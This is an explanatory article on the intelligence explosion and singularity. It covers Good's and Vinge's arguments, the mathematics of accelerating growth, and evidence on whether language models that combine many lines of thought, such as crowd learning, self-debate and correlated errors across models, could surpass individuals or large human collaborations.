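# The intelligence explosion: whether a machine could out-think any person, how sharply it might happen, and why its date is uncertain

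## What an intelligence explosion and a singularity are

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machines' abilities that would follow if artificial intelligence (AI) systems did the research that produces better AI systems. Each improved system would do the next round of research better or faster than its predecessor. "Singularity" usually means a point in history beyond which nobody can foresee human affairs, although some writers use it for the explosion itself. People disagree about whether either will happen. For decades, the debate was mostly among statisticians, philosophers and science fiction writers. It has since become a practical question because the leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research and development (R&D), as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

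### Good's argument

The usual starting point is a short argument by the statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than any person and could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Popular quotations sometimes leave out this proviso.

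*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives an earlier version of the argument with more of the steps. Good supposed that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers who had done that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, at many times the expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. They would then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. By "explosive" Good meant far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science, which is still a finite rate.

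He was also less sure in 1962 than the word "unquestionably" suggests. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case people would have only machines that were fantastically useful for retrieving information but otherwise uninspired. He thought it "odds on" that there is no ceiling. An editor's note at the end of the piece raised a different worry, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

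Good's standard compares a machine with individual people, so a machine could meet it and still know less than a profession does. The mathematician John von Neumann, whose own knowledge was exceptionally broad, complained late in life that no one could any longer have a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. In a subject that large, at least, outperforming any one person falls far short of outperforming everybody working together.

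### Where the word "singularity" comes from

That complaint appears in an obituary of von Neumann by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, which is also the source of the word "singularity" in this context. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. This single sentence in a long memoir doesn't mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two friends came up with the phrase.

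The phrase has a technical meaning, which both men would have known. Near an essential singularity, a mathematical function takes almost every possible value, however close one gets, so there is no sensible way to extend the function to the point itself. Whether they had this in mind is a guess, but Ulam does describe von Neumann's habit of forecasting politics from ancient history as "a sort of analytic continuation". Mathematicians use analytic continuation to extend a function beyond the region where it is already known, but the method fails at an essential singularity.

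Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to superhuman minds. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal technical progress. For Vinge, the essence of the Singularity was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, without which there would only be a glut of technical riches. He thought this intelligence might come from AI, but also from large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain.

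Vinge used an analogy to argue that people can't foresee what lies beyond the singularity. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. In his view, minds that ran such experiments much faster still would be as remote from people as people are from the lower animals. He added that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate carefully, had begun to feel an opaque wall across the future. His argument is a decent reason to distrust detailed pictures of a world with such minds in it, but a much weaker reason to think that nothing can be known about that world, and Vinge thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions and make things go less badly.

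### Three claims that people run together

Between them, these authors make three separate claims:

- Machines will surpass any person at intellectual work.
- Progress will then accelerate sharply.
- Nobody can foresee the outcome.

The claims appeared at different times. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". It dates Good's first account of the explosion to 1959. Later authors combined the ideas. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treated "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. That definition merges the overtaking with the acceleration and leaves out unforeseeability. It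 also sets a higher bar than Good did, by comparing machines with the whole species rather than with one person.

Each of these claims can fail while another holds. Even if machines overtake every person, progress could slow down if the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute Good's "unquestionably", arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop. AI might also advance quickly while the rest of technology is held up by laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulators, a possibility that Chan and colleagues grant.

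People who expect progress to accelerate once machines out-think humans usually assume that a shortage of brain power is what limits progress now. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) wrote that human brain power is arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. If that is right, a large new supply of brain power should speed up progress a great deal. If the real limit is how long it takes to run an experiment or build a factory, the new supply should speed it up much less.

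The acceleration could also happen without the overtaking. A company that could run an enormous number of merely competent AI researchers would have far more research labour than before, even if none of them matched its best human scientist. Ulam's version of unforeseeability doesn't involve a superhuman machine. And someone can accept both the overtaking and the acceleration and still make forecasts. For example, Good expected giant monthly strides in medicine, with overpopulation as one of the consequences, and Chan and colleagues propose policies for an intelligence explosion, which assumes that something about it is predictable.

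### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The first claim is also ambiguous because a machine could be better than a person at thinking in more than one way. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all fields of thought. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* divides the idea into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, summarizes them.

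A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. If an ordinary competent engineer's mind ran a thousand times faster than normal, she would get through a year of thinking in just under nine hours and have the same ideas she would have had at normal speed.

A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organization. For example, ten million AI systems, each about as good as a trained chemist, could divide up the chemical literature, check every published result and pool their findings. This form suits work that can be split into parts, and it improves with more members or better organization. Companies are the nearest thing to it today, but AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than present human groups.

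A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can follow a proof that a dog can't follow even slowly. Two decades before Bostrom's book, Vinge drew a similar distinction between "weak superhumanity", which is only fast thinking, and "strong superhumanity", which is something more. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He clearly expected the answer to be no, and he complained that most speculation about superintelligence considered only the fast kind.

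Bostrom argues that the forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but that any of them could eventually lead to the others. A fast enough mind, or a large enough group of minds, might work out how to build a mind of higher quality. A machine would therefore not need a higher-quality mind than a person's to start an intelligence explosion.

### How fast counts as an explosion

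Authors also disagree widely about what kind of acceleration deserves the name. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic AI-driven speed-up that fits years' worth of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

In the stricter, mathematical sense, a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows beyond every finite value within a finite time. Exponential growth doesn't produce one. If a measure of ability doubles every year, it reaches 1,024 times its starting value after ten years, and it stays finite however long one waits. But suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before it. All the doublings together then take 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … years, which adds up to two years. Because there are infinitely many doublings, the measure passes every finite value before the second year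 ends. This kind of singularity is a property of an equation and has nothing to do with whether historians or novelists can predict what comes after it.

In symbols, let *A* be the quality of AI software (how much performance a fixed amount of computing yields), and let its rate of improvement be d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*k*. Growth is exponential if *k* = 1 and slower than exponential if *k* is below 1. If *k* is fixed anywhere above 1, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, if *k* = 2 and *A* = 1 at *t* = 0, then *A* = 1/(1 − *t*), which reaches infinity at *t* = 1.

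Cunningham and colleagues use a separate, milder term, self-sustaining acceleration, for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers, computing hardware or other outside inputs. In the equation above, this happens when *k* is greater than 1. But *k* can change. It may start above 1 and drop below it when some input runs short, in which case progress accelerates for a while and then fades without anything going to infinity.

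Nothing physical will reach infinity, so the equation would stop describing the world some time before that. If AI progress ran at ten times its present pace for six months and then fell back to normal, five years of advances would have arrived in half a year. That would be an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition but not under Cunningham and colleagues'. Showing that AI capabilities cannot go to infinity therefore doesn't rule out years of progress arriving in months, which would bring most of what people hope for or fear from an explosion.

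### Language models and computing power

Good was thinking of hypothetical machines. Most of the systems in today's debate are built around a language model, so it helps to know roughly how one works.

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It handles text in tokens, which are chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. In the first stage of training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then nudges the numbers so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers. For subjects such as mathematics and programming, they also use problems where software can check the result. The model makes many attempts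 at each problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

To answer a question, the finished model produces one token, adds it to the text, and uses the longer text to produce the next. A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out in this way before its final answer, with intermediate steps, false starts and checks. Since every new token depends on the text so far, the working acts as scratch paper, and models can often solve harder problems when they have room for more of it. (It need not be a faithful record of the calculation going on inside the model.)

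All of this takes compute, the processing power of many specialized chips. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of it. Training compute is used to produce the model. Experimental compute is used to test ideas, for instance by training small models with a changed recipe to see whether the change helps. Inference compute is used to run finished models, including any doing research. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between these uses, so running more AI researchers can leave fewer chips for their experiments.

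An intelligence explosion could in principle draw on better chips as well as better software. Chan and colleagues concentrate on a software-driven explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, because new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, while an improved model can be used for further research almost immediately. A trained model is a file, so thousands of copies can run at once, each following a different chain of thought.

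## How one machine could combine many lines of thought and surpass any person

A line of thought is one way of approaching a problem, with its own knowledge, methods and likely errors. A person can follow only a few at once, and all of them draw on what that person has learned. A company can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, each of which has learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A machine that could combine enough different lines of thought might surpass any person, even if no single line was better than a good expert's. In Bostrom's terms, such a machine would be a collective superintelligence, or the beginnings of one.

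People who expect a machine to surpass any person by combining many lines of thought point to four mechanisms. Errors cancel when a machine pools many guesses. A model that learns from a crowd can outperform each of its members. A machine can combine facts that no one person has read together. A single model can also debate itself. The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven, and most work less well when the lines of thought share the same mistakes.

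### Pooling many guesses

Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and they guess 80, 110 and 125. The average is 105, which is off by 5, while the best single guess is off by 10. The average is closer because one guess was too low and two were too high, so much of the error cancelled.

The social scientist Scott Page calls the general rule the diversity prediction theorem:

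squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean, so it measures how much people disagree. In the example, the squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The guesses lie 25, 5 and 20 away from their mean of 105, and the squares of those distances average 350. The theorem gives 375 − 350 = 25, which is the square of the mean guess's error of 5.

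In the proof, *g* is a person's guess, *m* is the mean of the guesses and *T* is the truth. Each person's error, *g* − *T*, is the sum of (*g* − *m*) and (*m* − *T*). Squaring that sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero over the group because the differences from the mean add up to zero. The average squared error is therefore the average of (*g* − *m*)², which is the variance of the guesses, plus (*m* − *T*)², which is the squared error of the mean. Since this is algebra, it holds for any guesses, including biased or copied ones.

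The theorem guarantees only that the average guess has no larger a squared error than the typical member's, and it can easily do worse than the best member. If the three people had guessed 110, 120 and 130, the average would have been 120, with a squared error of 400 against the best guesser's 100. The average beats the best member only if the variance of the guesses is larger than the gap between the group's average squared error and the best member's. In the first example the variance is 350 and the gap is 275. In the second the variance is only about 67 and the gap is about 367, because everybody guessed too high.

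The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out a similar rule for votes on questions with one right and one wrong answer. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. With eleven such judges, the figure is about 92%. But if the judges always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time however many vote. And if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three independent judges is right about 35% of the time.

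A machine that answered the same question a thousand times and combined the answers could gain a great deal or nothing, depending on whether its errors differed from one answer to the next. Groups of people can benefit from combining answers in the same way, so this argument by itself concerns surpassing individuals and doesn't settle how a machine would compare with an organization.

### Learning from a crowd

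A language model pools many people's judgements during training. Because it learns to predict text by many authors, its probabilities for the next token are a blend of what those authors would have written. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used chess to show that a model trained by imitation can outperform the best of the people it imitates.

Researchers trained small models on text records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. One model saw only games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models received the moves and results, but no rules, no picture of the board and no ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. The models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. On the standard formula, a player rated 1500 should score about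 95% against one rated 1000. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

The explanation depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses from its probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move, including blunders, as often as its probability implies. Near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. Weak players make different blunders but agree on good moves, so choosing the most probable move amounts to taking a majority vote among them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that copies players at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs.

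Most of the benefit probably came from a few important moments in each game. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

The third model's failure suggests a limit to what combining players' moves can achieve. In positions common enough to compare, the stronger group's moves varied less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. The 1500-rated players all lack some understanding, and a vote among them can't supply it. The researchers warn that their result isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's, and a rating of 1500 is an ordinary amateur standard. Chess programs came to beat every human by other means,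 such as searching ahead through possible moves and, in AlphaZero's case, playing against itself.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked what kinds of crowd a model can outdo. They needed to know exactly what each writer of the training text knew, so they used simulated experts and fictional facts. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced its people and places with fictional ones, so that no model could have been trained on the facts before. They gave each expert a mix of true and false claims to believe, had the experts write paragraphs, and trained a model on them.

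In one experiment, each expert got only 20% of the facts right and made errors at random. As in the chess result, the model outperformed the experts it learned from. Trained on 100 of them, it answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the correct answer to a question came up more often than any single wrong one.

Real people often share misconceptions, which a majority vote will repeat. Another experiment addressed this case. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in a few subjects, and wrote mostly about those subjects. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy without having to identify the experts. Lawyers write more about law than other people do, so true statements about law can outnumber false ones even if most people are wrong about the law. The method fails on subjects where uninformed people write more than informed people, and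 some such subjects surely exist.

This explains why current chatbots visibly surpass any individual in breadth. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, and few people could discuss all three well. In each of those subjects, though, somebody already knew the information the chatbot provides.

### Joining facts that nobody has read together

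In a harder case, nobody has the whole answer but different people have parts of it. The classic example comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist, who in 1986 compared two bodies of medical research. One reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less prone to constrict. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold, tended to have thicker blood and stickier platelets. Researchers in one field hardly ever cited the other. Swanson combined the findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He had done no experiment, and every fact he used was already in print. A small clinical trial three years later gave the idea some support.

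The economist Benjamin Jones has given a reason to expect more gaps of this kind. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything, which he calls the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying longer or specializing more narrowly. In patent records, Jones found that inventors were making their first inventions later in life, specializing more and working in larger teams. If each specialist covers a smaller share of what is known, more pairs of subjects will have no one who has mastered both. Von Neumann complained of the same problem within pure mathematics.

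A language model can take in both halves of such a pair during training. Abreu and colleagues used their invented world to test whether it can also join them. They asked two-step questions that no expert could answer alone, because different experts knew the two halves. A question might ask for the official language of the country where a fictional person was born, when one expert knew the country of birth and another knew the language. To teach the model the form of such questions, the researchers included in the training data 80,000 two-step facts, each within a single expert's knowledge.

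The model answered 34% of the questions that required combining facts from two experts. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the most common entity of the right type, would have scored about 20%. The model was almost perfect on the single facts, so it nearly always knew both facts it needed but usually failed to connect them. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score only to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step before answering raised it to over 60%. Once the model has written down the country, some expert could have answered the remaining question.

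This was a small model, and today's systems are much larger and have far more training in writing out intermediate steps. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that a model has connected everything it has read. It is also evidence that a machine can do more than average its sources, by correctly answering questions that none of them could answer.

Swanson's task was harder in one respect, because nobody had told him that fish oil had anything to do with cold fingers, whereas the question about the fictional person tells the model which facts to look for. A million papers form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them worthless. A machine can look through many more of these pairs than a person can, but it needs some way of telling a promising connection from a coincidence, or it will produce more hypotheses than anyone could test. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves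 out "skill discovery", which means acquiring abilities that none of the sources had or could have assembled, so evidence about that has to come from real discoveries.

### Debate inside one model

In all of these cases, the lines of thought came from different people. A model might also generate them itself, within a single chain of thought. Kim, Lai and colleagues argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) that this is partly why recent models are good at hard problems.

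They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The models in each pair derive from the same base model, but only the first, a reasoning model, had extra training on problems with checkable answers. All four models worked through 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. Another language model then read their working and counted four kinds of conversational behaviour: asking a question and answering it, shifting to a different viewpoint, setting viewpoints in conflict, and reconciling them.

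After the researchers adjusted for the problem and the length of the working, R1's working was about 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain a question followed by an answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of viewpoint. The differences between QwQ and its relative were 46 and 38 points. On an organic chemistry problem, R1's working contained repeated objections to its own suggestions, while V3's contained no corrections and ended in a wrong answer. R1 also showed this behaviour more often on harder problems.

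A good solver might write this way without benefiting from it, so Kim and colleagues intervened directly. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to be active in a recognizable kind of context. One feature was active on expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". The researchers strengthened it in a smaller model derived from R1 while the model solved 1,024 puzzles from Countdown, a game in which the player has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

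Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening other, randomly chosen features helped much less, although the conversational ones among them helped about four percentage points more than the rest.

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct Countdown answers in the right format, but not for conversation. Its working became more conversational as its accuracy rose. They also first trained some models on examples of several characters solving problems together, and others on correct solutions to the same problems in a single voice. After 40 steps of further training, the models that had seen dialogue solved about 38% of puzzles and the others 28%. With a different small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. The advantage was partly in speed, since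 in the first model family a model without this initial training eventually caught up with the one that had learned from dialogue.

These results are hard to explain if the conversation has no effect on the reasoning. It helps to interrupt oneself, try something else and check the last step. It is much less clear that the benefit comes from the kind of diversity Page's theorem requires, in which the voices make different errors.

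One reason for doubt is that the researchers' measure counts a phrase such as "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, but a single careful person also writes this when checking an answer. Strengthening the surprise feature increased the number of explicit checks by nearly six per problem, so extra checking may account for a good part of the improvement. Countdown also suits this habit unusually well, because the player only needs to keep trying combinations and notice when one fails, without drawing on different kinds of expertise.

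Another reason is that every voice in the working comes from the same model. If the model is wrong about a chemical reaction, the sceptical and enthusiastic voices will probably both repeat the error. The language model that served as judge found more varied personalities and kinds of expertise in R1's working than in V3's. It can tell real speakers apart fairly well. On transcripts of human debates, it matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. But voices that differ in tone may still go wrong on the same problems. A sharper test would score each voice's position separately and measure how often the voices are wrong together.

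Two of the researchers went further in a later essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which states that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard problems. The experiments support a narrower claim, because the researchers intervened only on a small model playing one number game, and for the full-sized models the link between conversation and accuracy is statistical. The study gives good evidence that self-questioning improves a model's reasoning, but rather weak evidence that one model contains many independent minds.

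### How often models make the same mistakes

If one model's lines of thought share its errors, the obvious remedy is to combine models from different companies. Several researchers have measured how much independence this adds.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion. For human forecasters, the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3, according to earlier research that Spiro cites.

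Pooling forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and have no overall bias, and any two of them have errors with correlation *ρ*. Averaging their forecasts multiplies the expected squared error of a single forecaster by *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*. If *ρ* is 0, averaging a hundred forecasts cuts this error to a hundredth. If *ρ* is 0.2, three forecasts cut it by a little over half, and a very large number cut it by almost 80%. If *ρ* is 0.77, three cut it by about 15%, and no number can cut it by more than 23%.

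But the 0.77 probably overstates the problem. Spiro counts an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When something with a 10% chance happens, every sensible forecaster has forecast too low, so errors correlate even among people who think independently. The comparison with human forecasters is fair only if the human figures come from similar questions scored in the same way.

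*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by looking at which wrong answers models choose on multiple-choice tests. Among 71 models on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

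The questions may explain part of this result. A strong model gets the easy ones right, so its remaining errors fall on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the official answer key, and able people would agree with each other on those too. Whatever the reason, a vote among strong models will correct fewer errors than you would expect from Condorcet's arithmetic.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so weaker models that shared a mistake outvoted the strongest one. As in the second three-guess example, the group disagreed too little to make up for its weaker members.

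Discovery usually begins with open questions, and models may also answer these alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests that allow many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured the similarity between lists, with 1 as the maximum. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on which two models were compared. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from OpenAI both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

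*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers look more alarming than they should. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two answers to the same request will be far more alike than that, because they are about the same thing. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

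Some convergence remains even after accounting for the criticism. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. In a new collection of 750 metaphors for time from 15 more recent models, about 80% compared time to a river. But nobody has a good measurement of how varied people's answers would be. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and a crowd of people might well choose it just as often. The models also gave less common comparisons, such as to a glacier or a calligrapher, and a machine that generates enough answers will produce them.

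### Generating many attempts and checking them

Voting is limited even when the lines of thought are perfectly independent. An average can be a number that nobody guessed, as 105 was, but a vote can only produce an answer that somebody gave, and it tends to produce the common one. A new idea is nearly always a minority opinion at first. If one line of thought in a thousand suggested looking at fish oil, that suggestion would lose the vote.

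A machine can generate many attempts at a problem, check each one, and keep whatever passes, so it doesn't have to rely on a vote. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. It has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. A majority vote among the same attempts would almost certainly get it wrong. With a reliable check, one success is enough, even if all the other attempts make the same mistake.

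At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian law test, but this is only a weak hint of how much checking answers might help. On a question with four options, 15 independent random guesses would include the right one almost 99% of the time, and anyone with a perfect way of checking could check all four options. Having the right answer among the attempts means much more on a problem with countless possible answers, such as finding a proof or designing a molecule.

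Shared errors still matter here. If a model has no chance of solving a problem, a million attempts won't help, and if most of its attempts are repeats, a thousand may be worth only a handful. Developers can try to vary the attempts by giving the copies different instructions, tools or training. Changing the instructions has some effect, but perhaps not much. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, for instance by asking the model to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

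Checking can also improve the model itself. Kim, Lai and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct Countdown answers, and over 250 steps of training it went from almost none right to about 58%. It learned from whichever of its own attempts the program accepted, without imitating better players. It therefore isn't bound by the limit that Zhang and colleagues found for a chess mimic, which can't acquire an understanding that all its teachers lack. One copy can also start from another's partial result, much as the model in the invented world did better once it had written down the intermediate fact. A long series of checked steps can then reach a result that no single attempt would have.

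All of this depends on having a check that is easy to run and hard to pass with a wrong answer. Chess, number puzzles, formal proofs and many computer programs have one. In medicine, testing Swanson's hypothesis took a trial with patients. A machine with ten thousand such hypotheses could test only a few, and it would have to choose them by its own sense of what was plausible. If all its lines of thought shared a wrong idea about the disease, they would probably all miss the same good hypothesis.

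## How such a machine compares with a large human collaboration

Surpassing any single person may be a low standard, because large organizations already do it. No individual knows how to make every part of a modern airliner, yet manufacturers and their suppliers build hundreds a year. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, reports an argument by Bach that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than individuals. On this view, machines as capable as people would make organizations more powerful but would not introduce anything qualitatively new.

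Sotala replies that organizations have weaknesses that a group of digital minds might avoid. A company that hires more people gets more thinking done in parallel, but nobody in it thinks faster. It tends to become less efficient as it grows, and a faction can divert it from its original purpose. The harder test for a machine is therefore whether it could outdo thousands of people working together with the best tools they have.

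### Intelligence as a social achievement

Evans and colleagues think it is a mistake to compare a machine with a single person, because human intelligence is already a collective property and it is unclear what "human scale" would mean for one mind. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organizing minds, while the individual brain stayed much the same. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew. Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate for longer than a human lifetime. Sumerian grain accounting, for example, worked even though the scribes didn't understand its role in the whole economy.

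Language models continue this sequence because they learn from the written record of it. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from a mixed society of eight billion people and hundreds of billions of AI agents (systems that use a language model to plan and take actions). An agent with a hard problem might copy itself, give each copy a part of the problem and combine the results, and the copies might do the same with their own parts. Intelligence would grow "like a city". Much of the work would then be designing institutions for agents, with roles that function regardless of who fills them, like those of judge and jury in a courtroom.

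The scribe is a good example of a system that can do something none of its members understands. The historical evidence is weaker. In 2017 Alexandra DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Because individual brains changed so little during the later leaps, we can't learn from those leaps what happens in a society whose members improve along with its organization.

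A society of a hundred billion agents could also change quickly, compressing years of AI progress into months just as a single mind could. Evans and colleagues warn that fear of a single giant mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist, but many proposed policies for very fast progress would matter whether the progress came from one mind or a society of agents.

### What large groups of people have managed

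In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against the public. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day to vote on each move, and their side played the most popular choice. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

The crowd played far better than its typical member could have, but voting was only part of the reason. Four young players advised the voters. One of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, gathered analysis from strong players and an online forum, and the voters usually followed her recommendation. If nobody had done this work, the crowd would probably have lost much sooner.

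Ten years later, mathematicians tried something more ambitious. Timothy Gowers invited anyone to use the comments on his blog to help prove a theorem, and called the experiment Polymath. The theorem implies that in a kind of noughts and crosses with enough dimensions, nobody can fill even a small fixed fraction of the cells without completing a line. The participants wanted an elementary proof of a special case. *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) describes how the rules discouraged them from working alone for long without reporting back. They mostly exchanged rough ideas and didn't divide the problem into separate tasks. In five months, 118 people wrote 1,867 comments and found the proof they wanted.

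In *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021) analysed that Polymath project and four later ones that also led to publications, each with between 57 and 199 contributors. In four of the five, the most active tenth wrote about 80% of the posts, so a typical Polymath project was closer to a collaboration among a dozen mathematicians than to one among a hundred equal partners.

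Occasional participants seem to have mattered, though. The most active people wrote more in projects that had more occasional participants, and sometimes a single post from one of them turned the discussion in a new direction. But this evidence comes from only five projects, and an exciting problem might have both attracted occasional participants and made the regulars more active. The five projects were also successes, while several others stalled after promising starts because the ideas met obstacles and too few people kept paying attention, according to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014).

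A crowd may have little advantage over one person on a small problem. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) describes a contest problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad that 27 people solved together in 74 minutes, with 174 comments. Olympiad contestants work alone and get four and a half hours for three problems, an average of 90 minutes per problem.

A much larger collaboration became possible once software could check the contributions. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of operations, which are rules for combining two things into one, as addition combines two numbers. Participants asked which laws an operation must obey if it obeys certain others. For example, averaging two numbers gives the same answer in either order. But averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging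 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1. So an operation for which order doesn't matter can still be one for which grouping does.

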